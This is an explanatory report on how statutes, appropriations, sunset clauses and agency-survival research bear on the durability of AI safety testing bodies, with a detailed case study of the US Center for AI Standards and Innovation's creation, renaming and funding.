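# How law and funding sustain AI safety regulators and testing bodies

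## How a public body gets its existence, powers and money

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, South Korea and Canada have each set up a public body to test advanced AI systems or to supervise the companies that build them. These bodies examine AI models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some of them can also enforce rules. Ministers created some of these bodies by decision, while legislatures created others by passing laws. Some have funding for one year, and others have a funding plan for several. These legal and financial differences affect what a body can plan, whom it can hire and how much developers and governments trust it.

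A public body's existence, legal powers, money, leadership and mission can each be secure or insecure. Different people control each one, through different actions.

How easily a government can change or close a public body depends on who created it. A body has a statutory footing if an act of a legislature established it or gave it its duties, and only another act can undo that. A minister, president or department creates an administrative body, which the executive can rename, move or close without new legislation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute) are both administrative bodies.

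A body's legal powers let it act on others without their consent, for example by demanding documents, ordering a product off the market or imposing a fine. A legislature grants these powers and can withdraw them, and courts can narrow them. In the United States, an agency needs some form of statutory authority for all its functions, not only for these powers (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, Congressional Research Service). An administrative body therefore has to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for its parent department.

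A public body's money passes through several offices, and any of them can delay it. A minister or president usually appoints the head. A statute can fix the head's term or limit the grounds for dismissal; without such a statute, replacing the head takes a single decision. The mission, meaning what the staff actually work on, is the easiest to change. Where the law is broad or absent, a minister or a new director can reassign the body to a different subject by memorandum, and its name, staff and budget may all stay the same.

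An agency that is secure in one of the five may not be secure in the others. It can keep every duty in its statute while Congress provides no money to perform them, or still have money in its account when its legal existence ends.

### From law to spending in the United States

In the United States, the process begins with an establishing law, also called an organic or enabling statute. This law creates the agency or programme and sets its duties, either permanently or until a stated date.

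The enabling law or a later one may include an authorisation of appropriations, a provision on how much Congress may provide for a purpose, often for named years. It provides no money itself. Congress can fund the work without one, because an enabling law already implies permission to do so. According to Saturno, the phrase "authorized to be appropriated" only came into use in the 1920s. If an authorisation names a sum, that sum is advice to the committees that write the spending bills and a ceiling under House and Senate rules. Congress may still provide less or nothing, even if the law authorises "not less than" a certain amount. If a bill authorised $10 million a year for an AI testing body, the body would get no new money until Congress passed a second law.

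That second law is the appropriation, which lets a body spend public money. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016), the handbook of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, describes an appropriation as legal authority rather than cash set aside. It allows an agency to take on obligations, which are binding commitments such as contracts, and the Treasury to pay them, for certain purposes, up to a certain amount and within a certain time. The most common kind is one-year money, which an agency can commit only during a single fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. Multi-year money stays available for a longer fixed period, and no-year money stays available until the agency has spent it. When a fixed period ends, the agency can make no new commitments, but it can still pay for the old ones for five more years.

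After Congress appropriates money for an agency, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, apportions it, usually by quarter. The agency then allots its share to the officials who will commit it. The agency can sign contracts only after that, and it pays the money out last.

Congress often appropriates a lump sum that covers many activities. An agency needs statutory permission to move money from one appropriation to another, but it can move money within a lump sum as it thinks best, and the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that courts will not review such choices. A small testing unit that shares a lump sum with the rest of its parent agency can therefore gain or lose its budget through an internal decision, unless Congress has set an amount for that unit in law.

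### Why some expiry dates bite and others do not

Expired authorisations of appropriations are routine in Washington. In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counted 1,447 that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. Congress had still provided $494 billion for 2026 in connection with 512 of them. CBO estimated that 49 per cent of the authorisations in its fiscal 2024 count had expired at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980.

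Funding continues because the requirement for prior authorisation comes from the internal rules of the two chambers and, with few exceptions, not from statute. A member of the House can object to an unauthorised item when a spending bill reaches the floor, and if the objection succeeds, the item is removed. But the House often waives the rule in advance, and the Senate's version is narrower. Once the bill becomes law, GAO says, the appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization". In 2012 the Social Security Administration believed it had to stop two grant programmes because their authorisations of appropriations had expired. GAO told it to continue them because the enabling law was still in force and an appropriation was available.

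The lapse still leaves the programme open to that objection every year. A body created by executive order alone is in the same position, because the House does not accept such an order as an authorisation unless it is based on a statute.

A sunset clause ends a law or a body on a set date unless the legislature acts, usually by passing a reauthorisation, a new law that continues or revises the expiring mandate. Once a sunset takes effect, the agency ceases to exist and can take on no new obligations, even if it has money left, according to GAO's *B-246541* (1992), a legal decision on the US Commission on Civil Rights.

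The Commission's founding act was due to terminate on 30 September 1991. The Senate passed a four-year extension five days before the deadline, and the House passed a two-year extension on the last day. The compromise, a three-year extension, did not become law until 26 November. Before then, Congress passed a stopgap spending law and then a full-year one, both with money specifically for the Commission. GAO concluded that this funding was incompatible with the termination date and had suspended it, so the Commission had operated lawfully during the eight weeks after the deadline.

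GAO had reached the opposite conclusion in 1989 about the Solar Energy Conservation Bank. Congress had funded the bank and set its closing date, 15 March 1988, in two laws that it passed on the same day. GAO read the two laws together as funding the bank only until that date, and OMB refused to release funds afterwards. The Commission survived because a later appropriation named it. A lump sum for a parent department would probably not have been enough, since the Supreme Court held in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) that a general appropriation of that kind does not override another statute. The executive branch and the courts do not regard GAO's opinions as binding, so a body that relies on this reasoning to continue past its end date has an uncertain legal basis.

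Powers over private companies can expire in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* distinguishes expiring authority to act, including authority to collect fees, from expiring authorisations of appropriations. If an agency's authorisation of appropriations lapses, it can keep working as long as Congress funds it. But if its power to charge a fee or demand a document lapses, it can no longer legally do so, however large its budget.

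Congress sets many of these dates deliberately. At the end of the Second World War, an estimated 95 per cent of federal programmes, excluding one-off projects, had long-term or indefinite authorisation. Twenty years later, about a third of the budget depended on legislation that Congress had to renew every year. According to Saturno, Congress wanted influence over agencies and spending decisions, as well as closer review.

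### Late budgets, cancelled money and withheld money

Twelve appropriation bills are supposed to become law before each fiscal year starts. When they are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends funding, generally at the previous level. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department, so it depends on the Commerce, Justice and Science bill. Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025. Six weeks later, CBO (2025) still listed the House version of that bill as not past committee. A CBO (2026) list dated 3 February shows the bill as law.

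Fiscal 2027 has followed the same course. President Trump signed a continuing resolution on 2 September 2026 that runs to 11 December, and none of the twelve appropriations bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The law firm Akin's note *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB has already sent Congress its list of exceptions for a further stopgap to 31 March 2027. That would delay the decision until after 3 January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes over and may renegotiate the figures.

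Under a continuing resolution, an agency spends at last year's rate and generally cannot start new programmes. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) warns that agencies may also slow hiring, contract awards and long-term commitments while they wait. This affects a growing body more than a settled one. If Congress plans to double a testing unit's budget, the unit stays at its old size until the full-year bill passes or Congress adds an exception, known as an anomaly.

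If Congress passes neither a full appropriations bill nor a stopgap, the government shuts down. Agencies send some employees home without pay, keep others on for work the law allows during a shutdown, and pause much of their other work. Activities with multi-year or no-year money may continue. GAO has reported that agencies could still commit some of this money from the appropriations act for 2023 in fiscal 2026 or later.

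Congress can also cancel money it has already provided, by passing a law called a rescission. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, a large sum to spend over about a decade, and Republicans in Congress have since won a series of significant cuts to it. Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026) notes that the September stopgap protects the remaining money from another rescission, but only while the stopgap lasts. Multi-year funding protects an agency when a budget is late, but it also gives later Congresses more time to cancel the money.

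The executive can also endanger a public body's funding on its own, by withholding money Congress has appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the administration must release the money. In a "pocket rescission", the president sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, the Democrats in line to lead the two appropriations committees in January, both believe this violates the Act, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). One-year money is the most exposed because all of it expires every September.

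### Plans for several years in Britain and the European Union

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury holds a spending review every few years and gives each department a settlement, which is a plan of its spending for several years. The settlement is not a law, and the House of Commons still votes on each department's money every year. The Commons almost never refuses or reduces what the government requests, so a public body's funding is more at risk from ministers. The Treasury can reopen a settlement, and a department can often move money between its own programmes.

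The European Union sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027. The ceilings are hard to reopen because all the member states must accept them and the European Parliament must consent. Each year the Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a budget within the ceilings, and that budget fixes how much a given programme can commit to spending.

### Testing bodies, regulators and fees

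A body that tests models under voluntary agreements needs the developer's consent to get access to a model. It can warn ministers or publish what it finds, but it can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. The US centre and the UK institute work mainly in this way. A regulator has statutory powers to demand information, order changes and punish refusal. This difference affects which of the five things matters most. A testing body can become useless with its budget intact if its specialists leave or developers lose interest in cooperating. A regulator keeps its powers after such losses, although it achieves little without staff to use them.

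Regulators also have a source of money that voluntary testers usually lack. An industry fee is a charge or assessment that the law requires regulated firms to pay towards the cost of their regulator. Fee income can still depend on the annual budget. US national parks can spend the recreation fees they collect without going back to Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency collects a fee from makers of vehicles and engines for its compliance programme, but cannot spend the money until Congress appropriates it. GAO treats even fees that an agency may keep as appropriated money, with all the usual restrictions on its use, unless Congress has provided otherwise, as it has for some bank fees collected by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator. In the table, "funding outside appropriations" means money that a standing law lets a body draw without an annual vote,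 whether from fees or from another public source.

| Type of funding | Who can cut it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Congress, by providing less or by a rescission; OMB, by withholding, within legal limits that are in dispute | At the next budget; within days if funding lapses |
| Multi-year settlement | In the UK, the Treasury and the department's ministers, or Parliament in its annual vote; in the EU, the Parliament and member states in the annual budget | Within the year in the UK; usually at the next annual budget in the EU |
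| Industry fee | The legislature, by changing the fee law or letting it expire, or by refusing to release the proceeds where they need an appropriation | On the expiry date of the fee law, or every year where the proceeds need an appropriation |
| Funding outside appropriations | The legislature, by amending the standing law; the body's own head, where that law leaves the amount to the head | As long as a new law takes; at once if the head asks for less |

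## Permanent and temporary mandates: arguments and studies

A legislature that sets up a testing body or a regulator has to decide whether to put an end date on its mandate, the law that creates the body or gives it powers. A later legislature can reverse either choice by repealing a permanent law or renewing a temporary one. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that the two forms differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. A permanent law then stays in force, while a temporary one lapses.

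American legislators debated end dates for laws as early as the First Congress, when James Madison proposed one for a tax on imports. Some members thought it unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Madison's proposal won. Gerry's point applies to public bodies too, because holding one chamber or the presidency is enough for supporters to save a permanent body, or for opponents to let a temporary one end.

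### The case for a permanent mandate

Much of the case for permanent mandates is that they let people plan further ahead. A testing body competes with AI companies for a small number of specialists, and a specialist with a secure company job will want to know whether a new employer will still exist in three years. Research also takes time, because staff have to build a test for a dangerous ability, check that it predicts real harm, and repeat it on several generations of models. A director with eighteen months left on the mandate has a reason to choose projects that will finish before the renewal vote. These arguments are plausible, but the statistical studies of agency survival count closures and do not measure recruitment or research quality.

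An end date can also change how companies behave. Gersen expects private parties to respond too little to a temporary law if compliance is costly and they think the law will lapse. Such a company has little reason to build secure access for government testers or to train its own staff to work with them. If many companies hold back, the testing body will have little to show when its renewal is considered, and legislators may close it for a failure that the end date caused. Gersen notes the irony that legislatures will tend to end such laws when they ought to extend them.

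A company that hands over an unreleased model, or details of a weakness in it, also needs to know who will hold that material if the body closes. A permanent mandate only partly addresses this, because a later government may still move the body and its files to another department. Confidentiality rules that bind whoever holds the files would probably reassure a company more than a promise that the body will last.

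The political argument for permanence is that it protects a body from a hostile successor government. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicians in power expect to lose it one day. According to Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Moe's argument is that they therefore use their current authority to build agencies that their successors will find hard to influence. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described a different motive, in which politicians limit their own power so that others can trust them not to interfere later. For an AI testing body, those others would include companies deciding whether to share secrets with it.

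Both accounts assume that an agency's structure lasts. Lewis objected that if later politicians can easily close the agency, its design gives it little protection and the promise is weak. He suggested that detailed statutes, fixed procedures or budgetary devices might bind them more firmly.

Successful insulation also has drawbacks. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) raises the concern that the agencies that last longest may also be the least open to presidential direction, which would leave presidents less and less able to manage the executive branch. A permanent mandate also preserves drafting mistakes. If a law poorly defines the models it covers, the obstacles that stop opponents from repealing it will also stop supporters from correcting it.

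### The case for an end date

The oldest argument for end dates is that they force a review. The US Constitution allows Congress to fund the army for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in *Federalist* 26, arguing that it would make Congress debate and vote on the army at least every two years and so give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public.

Gersen also argues that legislators know more at a second vote than at the first, so deciding in stages is more likely to produce the right policy when the first version was probably wrong. He thinks this matters most for newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or have just caused harm, and politicians then come under pressure to act at once. Gersen recommends a presumption in favour of temporary laws, which let legislators act immediately and reconsider once the alarm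 has faded. He does not advise waiting, because the public may previously have underestimated the danger.

Gersen's main example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, in which Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. He suspects that the law was unnecessary, because the market in which insurers buy their own insurance had largely recovered from the attacks of September 2001 by the time it passed. The argument applies easily to AI, because the systems that a law covers can change completely within a five-year term.

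But legislators do not always use the information. Congress extended a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. Yet it let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992. It has renewed some environmental programmes by changing only the date, but it rewrote much of the Superfund law on toxic waste sites in 1986. Gersen had no comprehensive data and concluded only that the quality of these reviews varies widely.

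Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The legal scholar Ginsburg and his co-authors, who examined a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, list lower-quality law among the drawbacks of temporary legislation. Gersen concedes that legislators may give a bill less thought because it will expire. The other drawback Ginsburg and his co-authors list is that people may have to adapt twice, when a law starts and when it ends. If an AI testing law lapsed and was renewed late, for example, companies might dismantle their arrangements with the testers and then have to rebuild them.

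A temporary law is usually easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it. If its term is short, it also needs less defending, since few opponents will spend effort repealing a law that is about to expire. But its supporters have to win again at the deadline. Gersen shows that the total political effort could be higher or lower than for a permanent law, depending on the length of the term and how much legislators care about future effort. Either way, a later legislature has to do more of the work. Gersen cites research finding that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. An AI law up for renewal would have to compete with other expiring laws for committee time.

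Supporters also argue that end dates reduce capture, the undue influence of regulated firms over their regulator. Gersen works out what a favourable law is worth to a lobbying group. If the group gains v each year and values each later year at a fraction δ of the one before, a permanent law is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10 and a five-year law about 4.1. The group would therefore spend less to win a favourable five-year rule than a permanent one.

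The lower price also lets smaller groups afford to lobby, and every renewal gives legislators a chance to extract support from firms that want a particular outcome. But a lobbyist who misleads legislators at the first vote risks punishment at the second. Gersen calls his own estimates of the net effect highly speculative, so they do not show whether end dates reduce capture. He is more confident that a temporary law moves power from the agency to Congress, because the agency needs legislators' approval to continue.

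### Sunset reviews in the American states

The first American state sunset law dates from 1976, and about half the states later passed a version. Under these laws, an agency would end after a periodic review unless the legislature chose to continue it. The campaigning group Common Cause helped lead the movement behind them, against what it saw as an overgrown bureaucracy.

Enthusiasm for sunset laws faded quickly after the late 1970s. Agencies had to prepare for the reviews and legislative committees had to carry them out, and many people saw few benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1982 that only trivial regulations had disappeared, probably ones the states would have repealed anyway. William Lyons and Patricia Freeman found in 1984 that Tennessee's legislators reviewed agencies more under the state's sunset law. According to Gersen, it remains disputed whether the reviews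 made agencies more accountable.

Congress considered similar plans but never passed a general sunset law. A 1979 bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have scheduled reviews year by year for groups of related agencies. The president would have sent recommendations to Congress, and if committees did not act on them within a year, each chamber would have had to vote. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still wants a federal sunset commission to assess whether each agency is needed, although its stated aim is to close or privatise as many programmes as possible.

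The state reviews covered long lists of agencies, most of which few voters had heard of. An end date in an AI law would focus attention on one prominent body, which might make its review more serious but would also make it easier for opponents to organise.

### An illustration of the default rule

A calculation with invented figures shows how the default rule affects survival. Suppose a legislature creates two otherwise identical bodies, one permanent and one with a five-year mandate. In each five-year period, the legislature has a 10 per cent chance of repealing the permanent body's law and an 80 per cent chance of renewing the temporary body's.

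The permanent body has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, so its chance of surviving three is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. The temporary body's chance is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The permanent body is more likely to survive whenever the chance of renewal is lower than the chance of avoiding repeal. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the fifth row, which builds on the fourth.

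| Assumption (all figures invented) | Permanent body survives 15 years | Temporary body survives 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 73% | 51% |
| Chance of renewal rises to 95% | 73% | 86% |
| Chance of repeal rises to 25% | 42% | 51% |
| Temporary mandate lasts ten years, with no early repeal | 73% | 80% |
| Ten-year mandate, with a 10% chance of repeal in the first and third periods | 73% | 65% |
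| Permanent bill has a 40% chance of passing at the outset, temporary bill 60% | 29% | 31% |

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a law review article, models renewal as a choice between the temporary policy and the permanent law that would apply without it. Renewal then depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law, so the chance of renewal is not a measure of how well a body performs. If the alternative to an AI regulator is no oversight, legislators who find that unacceptable will renew even a mediocre regulator, but if they are content with it, good work may not save the regulator.

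A longer term helps only if opponents wait until the deadline to challenge the law. Gersen thinks they usually do when the term is short. With a ten-year term, he expects both sides to behave in the early years as if the law were permanent. But even a law with a short term can end early. Congress passed a five-year bankruptcy law in 1800 and repealed it after three years.

The last row matters most for a bill that does not yet have the votes. With the starting survival figures, the temporary version offers better odds if the permanent version is less than about 70 per cent as likely to pass as the temporary one. If a permanent AI law cannot pass, the realistic alternative to a temporary law is no law.

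The calculation also assumes that the three periods are independent, although one election can change the odds of both repeal and renewal. If a hostile government took over in the third period, raising the chance of repeal to 40 per cent and lowering the chance of renewal to 20 per cent, the permanent body's overall chance of survival would be about 49 per cent and the temporary body's about 13 per cent. If no bill could pass in the third period because of deadlock, the temporary body would be certain to end. The permanent body could not be repealed in that period, so its overall chance of survival would be 81 per cent.

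Survival in this sense is a low standard, since a body may survive with powers that no longer fit the technology. A renewal gives legislators an occasion to update those powers, while a permanent law may go years without being amended. But a renewal also reopens the whole law to negotiation, and opponents can demand weaker powers in exchange for their votes.

The calculation also leaves out funding. Even a permanent body may have to hold back on hiring and contracts when its annual budget is late. If Congress extends the present continuing resolution to 31 March 2027, an agency with one-year funding will learn its full budget halfway through the fiscal year and have six months left to spend any increase on recruitment and contracts.

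### How often American agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) compared the government agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 421 agencies in total, only 27 had closed, or about 6 per cent, which seemed to support the common belief that agencies almost never close. But this figure understates the closure rate over fifty years, because many of the 421 were created after 1923. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15 per cent had closed by 1973.

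Lewis reached a very different figure. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 is 59 per cent of 426.

One reason for the gap is that Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two dates. An agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither list, so his sample favoured agencies that last. He also studied only agencies within executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

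The other reason is what Lewis counted as an end. He counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if many of its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere, but not if it was only renamed or moved whole to another department. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) likewise distinguish the end of an agency from the end of its policy. Lewis's 59 per cent therefore overstates how often the government stops doing something. It also leaves out agencies whose mission changed while they stayed in place. The 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute would not count as an end under his rule, because the institute stayed in the Commerce Department.

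Lewis then estimated how different conditions changed an agency's risk of ending in a given year, if it had survived until then. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of agencies created by executive action, a difference Kaufman had not found. The risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. It rose most, by 236 per cent, when full control passed from one party to the other. A separate line in the budget made no clear difference.

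Agencies designed to be temporary ended at about four times the rate of others, judging by Lewis's published coefficients. But he was counting bodies such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress created for a task with a natural end. The finding is therefore weak evidence about sunset clauses, which can make a regulator's law expire every five years even though its work continues indefinitely.

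Statutes may also protect agencies less than they appear to, because Congress is more likely to write a law for an agency that already has broad support, and that support may itself help keep the agency alive. Lewis allowed for party control, war, unemployment and some features of the agency, but he had no direct measure of its support. A statute might not have given one of the weaker agencies the full benefit.

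In Lewis's data, divided government made agencies less likely to be closed because opponents could not agree on closing them. A sunset clause would reverse this effect, since the same disagreement could block a renewal, so the estimate does not apply to a body whose mandate expires.

### When agencies are most at risk

Researchers have disagreed about how an agency's age affects its survival. The economist Anthony Downs argued that an agency is most vulnerable at the start and becomes safer as it gathers supporters. Theories like Moe's imply that an agency's founders protect it best at the start, and that it faces more danger as their coalition breaks up.

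Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of closure starts low, rises as failures become known, and falls again if few have emerged. They argued that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or a serious failure. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, politicians wait for more evidence before they act.

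They tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, excluding those designed to be temporary. Of these, 227 had ended by the end of 1997. The risk first rose and then fell, as they had predicted, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. It came at about five years in the raw data and between five and twelve in their fitted models. In a model that estimated each year separately, they could not distinguish the risk in year two from that in year five. Their abstract gives five years as the peak, while their conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate.

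On either estimate, AI bodies founded since 2023 are still in their high-risk years. A five-year sunset clause could put the renewal vote near the peak in risk, when politicians have seen the first failures and the body has had little time to build support. If the later estimate is right, a term of ten or twelve years might only move the vote to another high-risk year. This is an inference from how permanent agencies fared, since the sample left out temporary ones.

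Carpenter and Lewis also separated agencies created by a president's executive order from those created by a department's own order. Their coefficients imply that agencies created by a department had about 68 per cent of the risk of termination of those created by a president, and agencies created by statute had about 35 per cent. An AI testing unit that a department set up without a law belongs to the middle group. The same caution about existing support applies, and Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that they had no measure of interest-group support.

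Budget deficits made agencies less likely to be closed, contrary to the usual belief that governments close agencies to save money. Carpenter and Lewis explain that closing an agency has its own costs, including severance pay and replacement arrangements, and that the agency's work often continues elsewhere. The effect weakened when they controlled for the number of agencies created each year, and it was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models.

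### Programmes, parties and the limits of the data

An agency can survive while Congress ends the programmes it runs. *Matters of Life and Death* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2007) studied programmes separately from the agencies that run them, and found that programmes ended sooner when the coalition behind them lost seats and lasted longer when it gained them. A 2010 version followed all 2,059 federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and distinguished those that ended from those that Congress restructured. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that cuts, alterations and eliminations were more common when control of Congress changed parties. Eliminations also spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

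The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their results in an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He said that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance over the full ten years is 34 to 40 per cent. A new majority could therefore rewrite or end a testing body's main programme even if an AI law kept the body itself in existence.

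Party politics also matters in Britain, where the government normally controls the legislature. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure, and agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat safer. Most of the other statistical evidence comes from the United States, where a president and two chambers can block one another, so its figures do not apply directly to a parliamentary system.

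The data also leave out many bodies that resemble AI testing institutes. Lewis excluded research institutions, advisory commissions and offices too small to appear in the *Government Manual*. A unit of a few dozen specialists inside a larger scientific agency would probably not have entered his data. If such a unit had closed or lost its staff to another project, neither his count nor the one he made with Carpenter would have recorded it.

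## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: created without a law

The US centre tests AI models with their developers' consent and works on technical standards for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. No act of Congress established it, but it has survived a change of president and the repeal of the executive order that led to its creation.

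### From safety institute to standards centre

Accounts of the centre's founding give different dates, partly because no law fixes one. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain on 1 November. The second date comes from a NIST (2023) notice, published on 2 November, which describes the institute as "announced yesterday".

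When the institute was announced in 2023, officials differed on whether it already existed. The Department of Commerce (2023) wrote that it "will establish" the institute, while Vice President Kamala Harris said that she and Biden "have established" it, according to *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI*, from February 2024, contains both versions. It names the first leaders, Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The institute received its first dedicated money a month later. Its start can therefore be dated to 2023, when it was announced, or to 2024, when it got its first leaders and money.

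Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order had assigned duties to the Commerce Department, which had presented the institute as a way to carry them out. Revoking the order ended those duties but did not close the institute, because the department had set it up inside NIST, which has its own statutes and appropriations. If the order had created a separate office, the revocation would probably have closed it.

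By Lewis's figures, this was still a dangerous time for an agency, because the new president came from the other party and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. The institute survived with a new name and a new purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make the change without a vote in Congress, and on 3 June 2025 he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

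The institute's purpose changed along with its name. The 2023 plan covered standards for safety and testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms. Lutnick's version concentrated on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through the AI systems of US adversaries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) said the centre would stay within NIST and be industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

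Testing of advanced models continued under both presidents. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to write the centre into law. He told a House hearing in early 2026 that the old institute and the new centre had "many of the same functions", MeriTalk reported. He also called it unhealthy for each administration to set up a new agency.

Nobody has tested why the institute survived, but its work was probably easy to fit to the new administration's aims. Testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons counts as national security work under either party. The centre could also use the same methods to test foreign competitors' models, and in September 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. No statute protected the parts of the 2023 plan that did not fit the administration's aims.

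The centre's purpose has remained unsettled since then. At the hearing in early 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that standards were "the focus that they should have". In July he told the same committee that the centre needed people who could do "the important work of testing and evaluation", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The two statements are compatible, since good standards depend on good tests, but a manager choosing between hiring a cyberattack specialist and a standards writer would have drawn different conclusions from them.

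### Ten million dollars a year

The institute began without an appropriation of its own. The fiscal 2024 spending law then included $10 million to set it up, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop reports the same amount for each of the next two years.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation for the centre | Other money | When Congress settled the year's funding |
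|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None reported | March 2024, five months into the year |
| 2025 | $10 million | None reported | March 2025, by a continuing resolution for the whole year |
| 2026 | $10 million | About $5 million from a loan | 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the year |
| 2027 | Not settled | Possibly the rest of the loan | Stopgap funding runs to 11 December 2026 |

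Congress has therefore been late with the annual funding bill every year since the centre was created. Strong opposition to the final bill did not cause the delay for 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to fedbudgetguy's budget tracker, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

The wording of the 2026 grant makes the centre's funding less secure than the steady figure suggests. Congress sets the amount in an explanatory statement, which accompanies the spending law and specifies how agencies should divide their money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, but "up to" $10 million to the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre $6 million, for example, and still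 comply. Agencies usually follow these statements to keep the goodwill of the committees, but the statements are not legally binding unless the spending act makes them so.

The centre's budget does not automatically grow with that of its parent, NIST. NIST's total for 2026 rose by $392 million to $1.85 billion, while the centre's stayed at $10 million, about half of one per cent of the total.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. This includes an extra $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Congress created the fund in 2017 to pay for new technology in civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, oversees it.

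The loan raises the centre's annual budget by half, but it is a poor basis for permanent posts because it runs out after two years and the centre may have to repay it. Since May 2025 the General Services Administration has favoured full repayment, though it may accept less for urgent projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). Full repayment would cost the centre a year's appropriation. Repaying in five equal annual instalments, for example, would take $2 million a year from its $10 million budget.

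The centre cannot count on a second loan either. Congress gave the fund $100 million in 2018, a further $1 billion in 2021 and $50 million in 2023, then took back $100 million in 2024. Both chambers propose giving it only $5 million for 2027, half the loan the centre already received.

### The budget for 2027

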